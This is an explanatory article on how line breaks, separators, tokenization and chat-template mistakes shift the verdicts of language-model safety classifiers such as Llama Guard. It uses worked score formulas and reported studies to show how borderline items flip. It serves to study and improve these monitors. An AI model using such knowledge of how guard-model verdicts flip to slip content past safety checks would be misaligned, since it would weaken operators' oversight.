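# How prompt formatting and template errors change the verdicts of language-model safety classifiers

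## How a language-model safety classifier reaches a verdict

A safety classifier is a language model used to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies place them around chatbots to stop harmful requests and replies, developers use them to monitor AI agents (models that act through software tools), and researchers use them to score safety benchmarks. The classifier receives a prompt containing rules, the text to judge and an instruction about how to answer, and returns a verdict.

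The verdict should depend only on the rules and the text being judged, but it also depends to some degree on details that don't change the meaning, such as a line break, a space or the choice between two synonyms in the policy. Sometimes the verdict changes because an engineer mistakenly assembled the prompt in a format that was not in the model's training data. Deliberate evasion, where an attacker alters text to get past a filter, is a separate problem with its own literature.

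### Guard models and LLM judges

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to give safety verdicts. Meta's Llama Guard is a widely used open family of guard models. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) built the first version from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. An in-house team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses by hand, and a quarter of these were kept for evaluation.

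An LLM judge is a general language model given written instructions to grade or label another model's output. It has not been trained for that task, so it relies entirely on the instructions, which can be very short. The judge prompt in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) consists of a safety standard, the input, the output, and an instruction to answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe".

There is no sharp boundary between a guard model and a prompted general model, because a guard model also takes its policy from the prompt, and an operator can replace that policy. The guard model's training still affects its verdicts, though. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Llama Guard did better overall with the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky in its prompt than with its own categories, but it still did worse than the general model it came from on all four test sets.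 *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) explains that the usual reasons for running a guard model anyway are cost, speed and strict adherence to a policy.

Guard models do most of the filtering of live traffic. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual arrangement, in which the guard model checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and the system rejects the message or blocks the reply if the verdict is unsafe. A classifier that monitors an agent judges a trajectory, the record of what the agent received and did, usually to decide whether an action broke a rule. Chat guards, according to *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), instead treat safety as a property of text in isolation. Benchmarks rely heavily on LLM judges. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and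 Xie (2026) point out that agent-safety benchmarks use the judge's verdicts as a proxy for the truth, and that model rankings and deployment decisions then depend on them.

### Assembling one Llama Guard prompt

Inan and colleagues illustrate their classifier with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an agent who replies that one should go to the zoo and steal one. Suppose an operator wants a verdict on the reply. Meta publishes a prompt template for Llama Guard 3, that is, a fixed text with gaps for the policy and the conversation, and the operator fills it in like this:

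1. **The task line** is an instruction to check for unsafe content in one party's messages "according to our safety policy with the below categories". The gap in this line takes the role name, here "Agent".
2. **The category list** is the policy. It sits between an opening and a closing tag, with one category per line, from S1 (Violent Crimes) to S13 (Elections). The operator can add a description under each category, or write new categories altogether.
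3. **The conversation** sits between a second pair of tags. The word "User" and a colon introduce the question about the tiger, and "Agent" and a colon introduce the reply. If the operator wanted a verdict on the question alone, the reply would have to stay out.
4. **The role name** returns in the closing instruction, which limits the assessment to the last message from that role.
5. **The output instruction** fixes the shape of the answer. The first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the violated categories, separated by commas.
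6. **The chat template** wraps all of this. It is the rule that turns a list of messages into the exact sequence a model was trained on.

The last step wraps the body from steps 1 to 5 in special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure. A chat model only continues a sequence, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide stresses, and these tokens show where each message begins and ends. Llama Guard 3's prompt starts with a start-of-text marker, followed by markers around the word "user", the body, an end-of-turn marker, and markers around the word "assistant". The model then generates its verdict. The tags around the categories and the conversation look like special tokens but are ordinary text.

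For the tiger, a correct answer would be "unsafe" and, on the next line, "S2", the code for non-violent crimes such as burglary.

Even a careful engineer can end up with more than one version of this prompt, because Meta's template does not match the complete example printed further down. The example lacks the word "to" in "according to our", adds the word "message" after the role name in the closing instruction, drops a blank line before that instruction, and puts a space before each dash in the output instruction. Meta does not say there which version is closer to the training data.

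The template also changes between releases. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* page shows nearly the same body inside a different wrapper, with 11 categories. Code S5 means specialized advice in Llama Guard 2 but defamation in Llama Guard 3. Meta changed the special tokens again for Llama Guard 4, which has 14 categories and was released in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page. Other developers borrow the layout and alter it. The template for Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard in NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* keeps the tags but writes "user" in lower case and requires the answer as JSON, a structured data format.

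### From tokens to a score

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or stretches of white space from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, and the model receives only the numbers. A second line break or a leading space can change the token sequence, even where a human reader would not notice it. Capitalization can change it too. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used lower-case label words (the words that stand for the verdicts) because its tokenizer makes "Safe" one token and "Unsafe" two.

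For the next position in the sequence, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) counted only 20 that a Llama Guard answer needs: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14, the letter S, a comma, a line break and the end-of-turn marker. They removed the other tokens from the output layer to make the model fit on a phone.

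A printout in ctdfuji's thread *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the probability of each token in the model's answer. In one example, a user says they feel low, and the reply is to go to a bar and get wasted. The model produced "unsafe" with probability 0.97, then a line break and "S", each with probability almost exactly 1. It then completed the category code with "2", which had a probability of only 0.73. For a harmless question about how to kill a process in Linux, it produced "safe" with probability 0.9998.

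To get a single score, Liu and colleagues keep the logits of the label words and ignore all the others. With two label words this gives

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

where z stands for a logit. Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(z_unsafe) leaves

**p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))**, with d = z_unsafe − z_safe.

Only the difference d matters. When d is zero the score is 0.5, and as d grows the score approaches 1.

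The model card in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* listing recommends a second way to compute a score, which does not always agree with the method above. It uses the probability of the first token, taken over the whole vocabulary. This works if the first token is a label word. In *Tutorial*, a guide for other users of the same model, LuisVasquezBSC found that the model's answers began with white space, followed by the label word. LuisVasquezBSC fixed this by adding two line breaks to the end of the prompt, so that "safe" or "unsafe" had to come first.

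The operator then needs a threshold, the score at or above which an item counts as unsafe. A common choice is 0.5, but operators can set it higher or lower. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Bangla text that uses a threshold of 0.43 in experiments and 0.35 in deployment, where the aim is to catch more unsafe text. The filter is a simple statistical model rather than a language model, but the threshold works the same way. Finally, a program reads the score or the generated text and acts on it. Some programs read only the text. For example, the Llama Guard wrapper in Mozilla.ai's *llama guard* documentation returns no score, so its users have no threshold to adjust. If the program can't find a verdict in the output, the result is a parse failure.

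The formula can be used to calculate the effect of a formatting change. In a hypothetical example, an extra line break adds 0.5 to d for every item.

| Item | d before | Score before | d after | Score after | Verdict at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.57 | safe, then unsafe |
| Clearly safe | −4 | 0.02 | −3.5 | 0.03 | safe both times |

The line break shifts d by the same amount in both rows, but only the borderline item changes its label. At a threshold of 0.5, this line break would flip exactly the items whose score started between about 0.38 and 0.5. Moving the threshold changes which items flip. At 0.43, the borderline item counts as unsafe with or without the line break, while an item at d = −0.5 flips because its score rises from 0.38 to 0.50.

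Perhaps few real items sit close enough to the threshold for this to matter. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and another guard model, WildGuard, made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%, which corresponds to a d above 2.2 or below −2.2. A shift of 0.5 would not change those verdicts.

The invented case assumes that every item shifts by the same small amount, but real items shift by different amounts. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded chatbot responses without changing their meaning and counted how often at least one rewording pushed the score across 0.5. For the larger Llama Guard 3 model, this happened to 83% of the responses with middling scores and 0.25% of the confidently safe ones, much as the formula would suggest. But it also happened to half of the confidently unsafe ones. That last figure calls for some caution,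 because "confidently" began at a d of only 1.1 and the round percentages suggest that the groups may have been small. The formula gives the effect of a shift once its size is known, but finding the size takes an experiment.

This account fits some classifiers poorly. If an LLM judge writes a rationale before its verdict, d depends on the rationale as well as the prompt. Some newer guards do not generate a label word. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a small model that rates several aspects of safety in a single pass. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a model trained to label every token of a response, so it can mark where the text turns harmful. Both models still turn scores into labels, so the verdict on an item near the boundary can still flip.

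### Formatting choice, template error or change of meaning

When two versions of a prompt produce different verdicts, the first thing to settle is what kind of difference lies between them.

A formatting choice selects one of several valid forms. For example, an LLM judge's prompt might put the heading "[Model Output]" or "Response:" above the text being judged. Neither is more correct, because the model wasn't trained on either one for this task. If the verdict changes with the heading, the classifier is sensitive to formatting, and there is no correct heading to restore.

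A template error occurs when a prompt departs from the format the developer used in training, and the fix is to restore that format. The typical error is using the wrong special tokens, which Hugging Face warns can make a chat model perform drastically worse.

A change in the prompt's meaning alters what the policy permits or what the classifier has to judge. A different verdict may well be correct then, and should not count against the classifier.

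Even a small edit to the prompt can change the correct verdict, so the size of an edit doesn't show whether the verdict should change. In the tiger prompt, replacing "Agent" with "User" and removing the reply changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe, since there is nothing wrong with asking how to buy a tiger. Deleting one line from the category list can have the same effect. Inan and colleagues trained their classifier for this by removing every category that the text violated from some training examples and changing the label to "safe".

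Whether a prompt variation is a formatting choice or a template error also depends on the model. A lower-case "user" before the message matches the documented template for NVIDIA's guard but not the one for Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues shuffled Llama Guard's category numbers during training so that the model would not memorise the format, which makes the numbering a formatting choice by design, at least for the version they trained. Sometimes an outsider cannot tell whether a variation is an error. Meta published two versions of the Llama Guard 3 prompt, and both may be harmless, or one may contain a small template error.

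Changes of form are harder to tell from changes of meaning in policies than in separators, because it can be unclear whether two wordings permit the same things. Weng and colleagues moved exceptions to the top of a safety policy and treated this as a change of form only. In their example, the original clause is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The rewritten version begins with the exception, making sharing "acceptable" once someone has verified proper authorization, and then calls sharing without authorization a violation.

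The two versions of the policy can reasonably be called equivalent, since both forbid unauthorized sharing and the order of sentences in a policy does not normally give one priority over another. Three annotators also compared the original and the rewrite on six points: the force of the rule, its scope, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default verdict, and the level of risk that counts as a violation. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six unchanged.

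Even so, the example seems to do more than move an exception. The original clause only prohibits unauthorized sharing, while the rewrite explicitly permits authorized sharing. For example, an agent might have verified authorization to share a customer's address, and share it with someone who has just threatened that customer. Under the original clause, the authorization removes one objection, and another rule in the policy against enabling physical harm can still apply without any conflict. Under the rewrite, a judge has to weigh the permission to share against that prohibition. The two versions would lead a careful reader to the same verdict in most cases, but probably not in all of them.

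A practical test is therefore to look for a case that a careful reader would decide differently under the two wordings. If the exception moves to the top and keeps its original words, such a case is hard to find, and the move is a formatting choice. If the wording changes from "must not, unless" to "may, if", such cases exist, and part of any change in verdicts may be legitimate. Weng and colleagues made a similar distinction elsewhere. They did not treat a policy rewritten to describe safe behaviour first as equivalent to the original, because the rewrite can change which verdict the policy favours when the evidence is incomplete.

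### Flips, noise and error rates

An equivalent rewrite changes a prompt's form but not what it asks or permits. Five measures describe how such a rewrite affects the verdicts and how accurate the original verdicts were. The repeat noise and excess flip rate below are from Weng and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge of agent trajectories. The two error rates are from Meta's own test of Llama Guard 3 on English responses.

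| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | A change of verdict on the same item when only the form of the prompt or text has changed | The borderline item above: 1 flip |
| Repeat noise | How often the classifier changes its verdict when it gets exactly the same input again | 6.8% |
| Excess flip rate | The flip rate under an equivalent rewrite minus the repeat noise | 1.1% |
| False negative rate | The share of unsafe items that the classifier labels safe | 6.9% |
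| False positive rate | The share of safe items that the classifier labels unsafe | 4.0% |

Repeat noise exists because a language model's output can vary from run to run. If a program draws the answer at random according to the probabilities, the classifier will call an item with a score of 0.6 unsafe about three times in five. Some variation remains even when the temperature (the amount of randomness in the draw) is set to zero, which should remove it. Weng and colleagues measured this noise by running each prompt three times at temperature zero, comparing the three possible pairs of verdicts, and calculating the share of pairs that disagreed.

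Under equivalent rewrites of the policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, changed about 4.3%. Subtracting the noise, meaning the rate at which each model changes its verdict on a repeated prompt, reverses the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a noise rate of only 0.7%, so its excess flip rate was 3.6%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rewriting itself therefore had more effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. Whether that makes it the worse classifier depends on the use, since an operator who runs each item once is exposed to both the noise and the effect of rewriting.

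A flip is also different from an error, because it corrects the verdict if the first one was wrong. Flips in opposite directions can leave the error rate unchanged. If a new template changes the verdicts on five of 100 unsafe items from "unsafe" to "safe" and on another five from "safe" to "unsafe", ten verdicts have changed but the false negative rate is the same.

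## Changing one separator or space

The smallest rewrite that keeps a prompt's meaning swaps a single character, such as the line break between two parts of the prompt. Researchers have measured the effects of such swaps mostly on general question answering, where one swap can turn a quarter of a model's answers from right to wrong.

### Thirty separators

Evaluators often put a few solved questions before the real one to show a model what an answer should look like. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the character separating these examples matters. They tried the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, including the comma, "#", "&" and "?". They kept the questions and examples the same, and sent everything as one user message in the model's own chat template.

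The main tests used three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-challenge, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU with the best and worst separators, and the gap between best and worst, in percentage points, on each benchmark.

| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | Range, MMLU | Range, ARC | Range, CommonsenseQA |
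|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (!) | 40.0 ($) | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 16.0 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The abstract puts the variation on MMLU at "±23%", which is Qwen's full range from the worst separator to the best, not a swing in each direction. The range should be 25 points, because Su and colleagues took the score with "#", 41.5%, as Qwen's worst, although their full list of scores has 40.0% for the dollar sign.

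The separator's effect depended as much on the benchmark as on the model. The separator that lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 25 points made almost no difference on ARC-challenge, where all 30 scores were within two points of each other.

A few separators also account for much of the range in scores. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored between 79% and 81.4% with 29 of the separators, and only the question mark lowered its score to 65%. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the separators, but 49% with a colon and 33% with a question mark. A question mark arguably isn't a neutral separator, since it normally ends a question. Su and colleagues scored the other models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, but for GPT-4o they had to extract the answer from the generated text, using a search pattern they rewrote after the standard one failed. Some of GPT-4o's low scores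 may therefore be due to answers that the program could not read.

Su and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that an evaluator can put any model in the lead by changing the separator. When the three smaller models share a separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five. Llama 3.1 8B never leads, though it comes within about two points of Gemma with the line break. It would come first only if the evaluator gave its rivals a different separator that suited them badly. Still, an evaluator who used line breaks would pick Gemma, and one who used exclamation marks would pick Qwen by almost five points.

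Using a larger model didn't reliably help. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a smaller range than the 8-billion version on MMLU and ARC-challenge but a larger one on CommonsenseQA. This is only one pair of models, but it counts against the problem disappearing as models grow. Adding more examples didn't remove the problem either. In a test with two to ten examples, Llama 3.1 8B had to sort bank customers' questions into classes with meaningless names such as "class_00", so it could learn the classes only from the examples. Its accuracy varied between 20% and 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

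### The 76-point figure

Two years earlier, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had varied the whole layout of a prompt. They wrote a small grammar that generates formats. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a placeholder for the text. Another string joins the fields. If the prompt lists options, the grammar also varies whether they are labelled with letters, digits or Roman numerals. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors and differ only in separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering. Sclar and colleagues took the possible values from formats that people had written and added rules against unnatural combinations.

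They then picked 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, drew 10 formats at random for each, and measured the spread, which is the best format's accuracy minus the worst format's. Running every format on every item would have cost too much, so their program, FormatSpread, spends half of a fixed budget searching for the best format and half searching for the worst. It gives more test items to the formats that look most promising so far. For the two most expensive models, they searched 320 formats per task.

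Later papers, including *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), repeat that scores from equivalent formats can differ by up to 76 points. The original paper reports that figure for LLaMA-2-13B, but it also reports a larger gap of 87.6 points for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 92% with the best format and 4% with the worst on one task.

Neither figure is typical. The median spread was 7.5 points with 10 formats. With 320 formats, the median was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5's largest spread was 56.2. Because a spread is the difference between the highest and lowest results, it can grow but not shrink as researchers sample more formats. This makes maximum spreads from different papers hard to compare.

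Most single edits had little effect. When Sclar and colleagues scored models by the probabilities of the options, 11% of single edits changed accuracy by five points or more. When they matched the generated text, 24% did. But some edits had drastic effects, which were hard to predict. On one task, removing the space after each double colon raised accuracy from 42% to 62%. On another, about stereotypes, accuracy was 4% with a colon after the field names and 83% without it. Matching generated text reversed that result, with 61% for the colon and 33% without, so the better format can depend on how the evaluator reads the answer. Good formats also didn't carry over well between models. A format that beat another on one model did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

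Results for newer models are mixed. *Prompt Design at Scale* describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the more capable model was less sensitive to format but still affected by it. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, with five ways of asking for the output, and found that sensitivity differed sharply between models. Much of the difference in accuracy was associated with whether a program could parse the answer. The five models in the separator study all came out in 2024. GPT-4o's result is a reason not to assume that stronger models are less sensitive, though they may well be.

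### Why one character can matter

One explanation starts from tokens. A tokenizer often merges a space with the letter or word that follows. For example, a prompt and its answer might together read "Answer: B". Here are two ways to divide that text, with ␣ standing for the space:

| Where the space goes | End of the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | `Answer` `:` `␣` | `B` |
| Joined to the letter | `Answer` `:` | `␣B` |

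An answer letter with a space before it and the same letter without one are different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these two tokenizations on MMLU. Every model tested was more accurate when the space was part of the answer token, and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B as the most accurate. Most models' answer probabilities also became more reliable. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from tokenization.

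Separators can merge with their neighbours too. In a tokenizer like Llama 3's, a space between two examples usually merges with the first word of the second example, whereas a line break usually keeps its own token. This may be why the space did so badly as a separator, but neither Su and colleagues nor Sclar and colleagues tested it. When a prompt is assembled from parts, tokenizing the complete text can also give a different result at the joins from tokenizing each part separately (*Positions Are Not Facts*, 2026).

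The other explanation is that some separators are more familiar to the model. Training data contains many lists and examples separated by line breaks and few separated by ampersands, so an unusual separator may make it harder for a model to detect where one example ends. Su and colleagues counted five separators in a public fine-tuning dataset, and line breaks made up 67% of the total. This is weak support because the dataset belongs to another model, OLMo 2, and frequency doesn't obviously explain why the exclamation mark was the best separator on MMLU for three of the five models.

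Su and colleagues did test one intermediate step, whether a good separator helps a model use the right part of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had to find a key among the examples and return the matching value, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They removed pieces of the input one at a time and scored how much the output depended on each. The correct key's score was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces, a statistically significant difference. So the separator seems to affect which examples the model relies on. But the test covers only one model, one task and two separators, and it doesn't show whether token merging, familiarity or something else produces the effect.

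Sclar and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before the model answered to identify which of 10 formats the prompt had used, with at least 98% accuracy on every task. Formats that were easier to tell apart tended to have larger spreads, but the correlation was moderate.

### Telling the model what the separator is

If a model has trouble detecting where the examples end, naming the separator in the prompt should help. Su and colleagues added a line before the examples to indicate that they were multiple-choice questions with answers, "separated by" the character in use. They left out Gemma, which has no system prompt. The averages below cover all 30 separators, and the ranges run from the worst separator to the best.

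| Benchmark and model | Average, not named | Average, named | Range, not named | Range, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 8B | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen 7B | 49.7 | 63.9 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| MMLU, Llama 70B | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| ARC, Llama 8B | 44.2 | 49.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC, Qwen 7B | 48.1 | 51.5 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| ARC, Llama 70B | 68.7 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 8B | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
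| CommonsenseQA, Qwen 7B | 81.7 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 70B | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |

Naming the separator raised average accuracy in every case, by 1.5 to 28 points. The range of accuracy across separators narrowed in five cases but widened in four, so Su and colleagues are only partly right to describe the result as a gain in robustness. On CommonsenseQA, the smaller Llama did much better on average but became more dependent on the separator. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 74% with the percent sign but stayed at 28% with the underscore.

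It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from naming the separator. On ARC-challenge and CommonsenseQA, the line naming it was apparently also the prompt's first notice that solved questions would follow, and Su and colleagues did not test such a notice alone. MMLU is probably the cleaner test because its prompts already had a description, which the team replaced. The gain on MMLU was large for Qwen and about three points for each Llama.

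Su and colleagues recommend the line break or the exclamation mark when the prompt does not name the separator. That advice fits the open models they tested, but GPT-4o had its third-lowest score with the exclamation mark and did worse with the line break than with most other characters.

### From exam questions to safety verdicts

Su and colleagues varied the separator between solved examples, which many safety prompts don't have. The Llama Guard prompt for the tiger conversation, for instance, contains only a policy and a conversation. An LLM judge whose prompt includes a few graded examples is much closer to their set-up. Both prompts still contain other separators, such as the line breaks between categories or the colon after a role name, which resemble those in Sclar and colleagues' grammar.

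Leaving out examples may make a classifier more sensitive to small formatting changes. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the probability of a response changes, per token, when one prompt replaces another with the same intent. Adding even one example almost always reduced this sensitivity considerably, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also found a substantial drop. Which changes matter most depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, changing the prompt template affected the chat version of Llama 3 8B nearly eight times as much as paraphrasing did when no examples were given, while paraphrasing had the larger effect on open-ended requests. Choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" is more like answering a multiple-choice question.

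Six of the 53 tasks that Sclar and colleagues tested ask for a label on an online comment, such as whether it is an insult. They did not single out these results, which are the nearest thing to a direct measurement. Across the six tasks, the gap between the best and worst of 320 formats ranged from 7 to 36 points for LLaMA-2-70B and from 1 to 10 points for GPT-3.5. On the insult task, LLaMA-2-70B scored 81% with its best format and 52% with its worst, while GPT-3.5 scored 77% and 72%.

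With two labels, a gap in accuracy also gives a minimum for the number of flips. An answer can change from right to wrong only if its label changes, so a fall from 81% to 52% on the same comments means that at least 29% of the labels flipped. The share is higher if some labels also flipped from wrong to right. These gaps compare extremes, and an operator who changes one space would usually see a much smaller difference. They still suggest that having only two labels does not protect a classifier from the effects of formatting changes.

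Accuracy can also hide a change in the false negative rate, which matters most to a moderator. Suppose a classifier judges 100 unsafe and 100 safe texts. With one separator, it misses 10 of the unsafe texts and wrongly flags 20 of the safe ones. With another, it misses 20 and wrongly flags 10. Accuracy is 85% both times, but the false negative rate has doubled. A benchmark that reports only accuracy, as those above do, would show no effect.

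Few experiments have tested safety classifiers themselves, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the separators or white space in the prompt while keeping everything else fixed. Weng and colleagues reworded the policy instead. *Style Over Substance* (2026) adds fixed strings before or after the reply being judged, and finds most judges robust to most of them. Changing white space inside the judged text is a different test, because the prompt around it stays the same.

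Guard models could vary less than the general models in these experiments, since their developers fine-tuned them for one task. An incidental result from Su and colleagues is consistent with this. To make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more robust, they fine-tuned it on data with randomly varied separators, but saw no consistent improvement over a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The ordinary model's scores varied by only about one to two points on each benchmark, so there was little to improve. They give no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it is impossible to tell whether the training removed the sensitivity or the model never had much. Even if fine-tuning does help, the benefit may be limited to prompts that resemble the training format.

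## Errors in the chat template and its special tokens

A guard model's chat template has a correct form, the one used in training, whereas there is often no correct separator. Engineers usually have software apply the template rather than typing it out, and several of the errors below arise because two programs both perform the same formatting step or neither does.

### Where the template comes from

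A chat template is a small program, usually written in the templating language Jinja. Model repositories on Hugging Face store the template with the tokenizer, and the function `apply_chat_template` runs it.

An ordinary chat model's template adds little beyond the markers, but a guard model's template can contain the entire moderation prompt. The template in *tokenizer config*, a settings file for a Llama Guard model, includes the task line and the category list, so a developer only has to supply the conversation. A template can also be added to a model's repository later, as Rocketknight1 did for Google's guard model ShieldGemma in *Add chat template*.

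Serving software, which loads a model and answers requests, can supply its own template. Ollama, a program for running models locally, packages Llama Guard 3 so that users send plain messages and get a verdict, as Ollama's *llama guard3* page shows. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *ASCII Attack* that ten of their eleven models had a template in the model file, while the eleventh relied on one built into Ollama. Updating the serving software could change the prompt for a model like that, although the two Ollama versions they compared used the same template.

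Developers also change templates to suit the serving software. In *Update tokenizer jinja template to support llama.cpp parser and README example*, mrutkows rewrote about 20 lines in the repository of IBM's guard model Granite Guardian so that llama.cpp, another serving program, could read its template.

### Why the verdict still looks normal

No step in the model's calculation rejects a malformed prompt. The two label words always have logits, so the score formula always returns a number between 0 and 1. The wrong template is also harder to notice in a guard model, which often answers in one word, than in a chatbot, which may ramble or write the user's next message.

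*Run the model, it return* describes an Ollama user whose chat model answered every message with only "safe" or "unsafe". The user found that the model's package included a guard model's template. The template was apparently enough to make an ordinary chat model produce verdicts in the expected format, so a well-formatted verdict is poor evidence that the right model received the right prompt.

Software catches some of these errors. Hugging Face's Transformers library used to supply a default template when a model had none, which led to problems, and it now raises an error instead, according to a reply in *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*. The Llama Guard code in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building AI applications, stops if two consecutive messages have the same role, as Llama Stack's *Add more debugging logs to when llama guard fails* shows. The serving program vLLM rejects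 conversations whose messages are in the wrong order if the model has a strict template (*Problem with Gemma3 and vLLM*). These checks only cover whether a template exists and whether the messages alternate, and none of them compares the finished prompt with the training format.

Errors that pass these checks can be hard to trace. In *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision*, a user reports that the model classified certain images as "unsafe" on a local machine but always as "safe" through Hugging Face's serving software, with identical prompts. The user suspects that the server wasn't processing the images.

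### Start tokens and the assistant marker

The start token normally comes first in every training example. If it is missing, the classifier processes the task line as if it came from the middle of a longer text. Duplicating the token creates a sequence that probably never appeared in the training data.

According to Hugging Face, a prompt can end up with two start tokens when the template writes one into the text and the developer tokenizes that text in a separate step, which adds another. Turning off the option that makes the tokenizer add a start token prevents this. But the template in *tokenizer config* contains no start token, so turning off that option would leave the prompt without one. That might be correct if the training prompts had none.

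Serving software can also change the number of start tokens. Gu and colleagues found that a newer version of Ollama adds a start token to prompts that bypass the template, while an older version does not. An engineer who sends Meta's complete prompt this way, including its start token, might get one start token before an update and two after it. No one appears to have publicly traced a guard model's wrong verdict to a start token, though this cause would be hard to spot.

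The assistant marker at the end of the prompt shows that a reply should begin. According to Hugging Face, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it if the marker is missing. A guard model might then write a few more words of the prompt before its verdict, or write the missing marker.

A missing marker is a particular problem for programs that take their score from the first output position. Suppose that, without the marker, "unsafe" has a probability of 0.0003 in that position and "safe" has 0.0001. Nearly all the probability is on other tokens, but a formula that ignores them gives an "unsafe" score of 0.75.

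The documented cases of a missing assistant marker involve chat models. kimimgo (2026), in *BUG*, fixed a problem in the fine-tuning tool Unsloth with models whose saved templates had lost the part that adds the marker. Unsloth refused to continue with these models, so the error was not silent. The closest case for a guard model is the white space that LuisVasquezBSC found before Llama Guard's label word, which also moved the verdict out of the first position. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3 adds no assistant marker of its own, which is harmless if the stored template already ends with one, as Meta's published prompt does.

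Meta's documentation also makes it easy for engineers to use the wrong markers. Llama Guard 2's prompt opens with Llama 3's start token but then uses Llama 2's instruction markers, so anyone who assumed that a Llama 3 model uses only Llama 3 markers would get it wrong. For Llama Guard 3, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists one token as the end-of-turn marker but uses a different one in the prompt printed below the list. Meta has since renamed the markers, and Llama Guard 4's tokenizer would presumably split the old ones into ordinary words and punctuation, so the classifier would receive stray text instead of a boundary.

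### A chatbot's reply labelled "User"

If a program labels a chatbot's reply as "User", Llama Guard treats it as a user's message, usually without the question that came before it. Many verdicts should not change, since the categories are the same for both roles. But a reply such as "about two bottles" is harmless on its own and may be dangerous after a question about lethal doses. This is why Meta's instructions require the user's message alongside the reply.

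This error is well documented in current software. In one of Llama Stack's recorded tests of its output filter, a chatbot says it has no personal name. The framework sends this reply to Llama Guard 3 under the label "User", with an instruction to assess the last User message. The verdict is "safe", which is surely right. The tests include other replies labelled "User" but no matching runs labelled "Agent", so they don't show how often the label changes the verdict.

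The label probably comes from the framework's design. Llama Stack's moderation function accepts only text, with no field for who wrote it. Older Llama Stack code also changed the first message's role to "user", because some guard models require a conversation to begin with a user message. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to documents, has a *llama guard moderator* that deliberately uses the user role for both questions and answers, according to a comment in the code.

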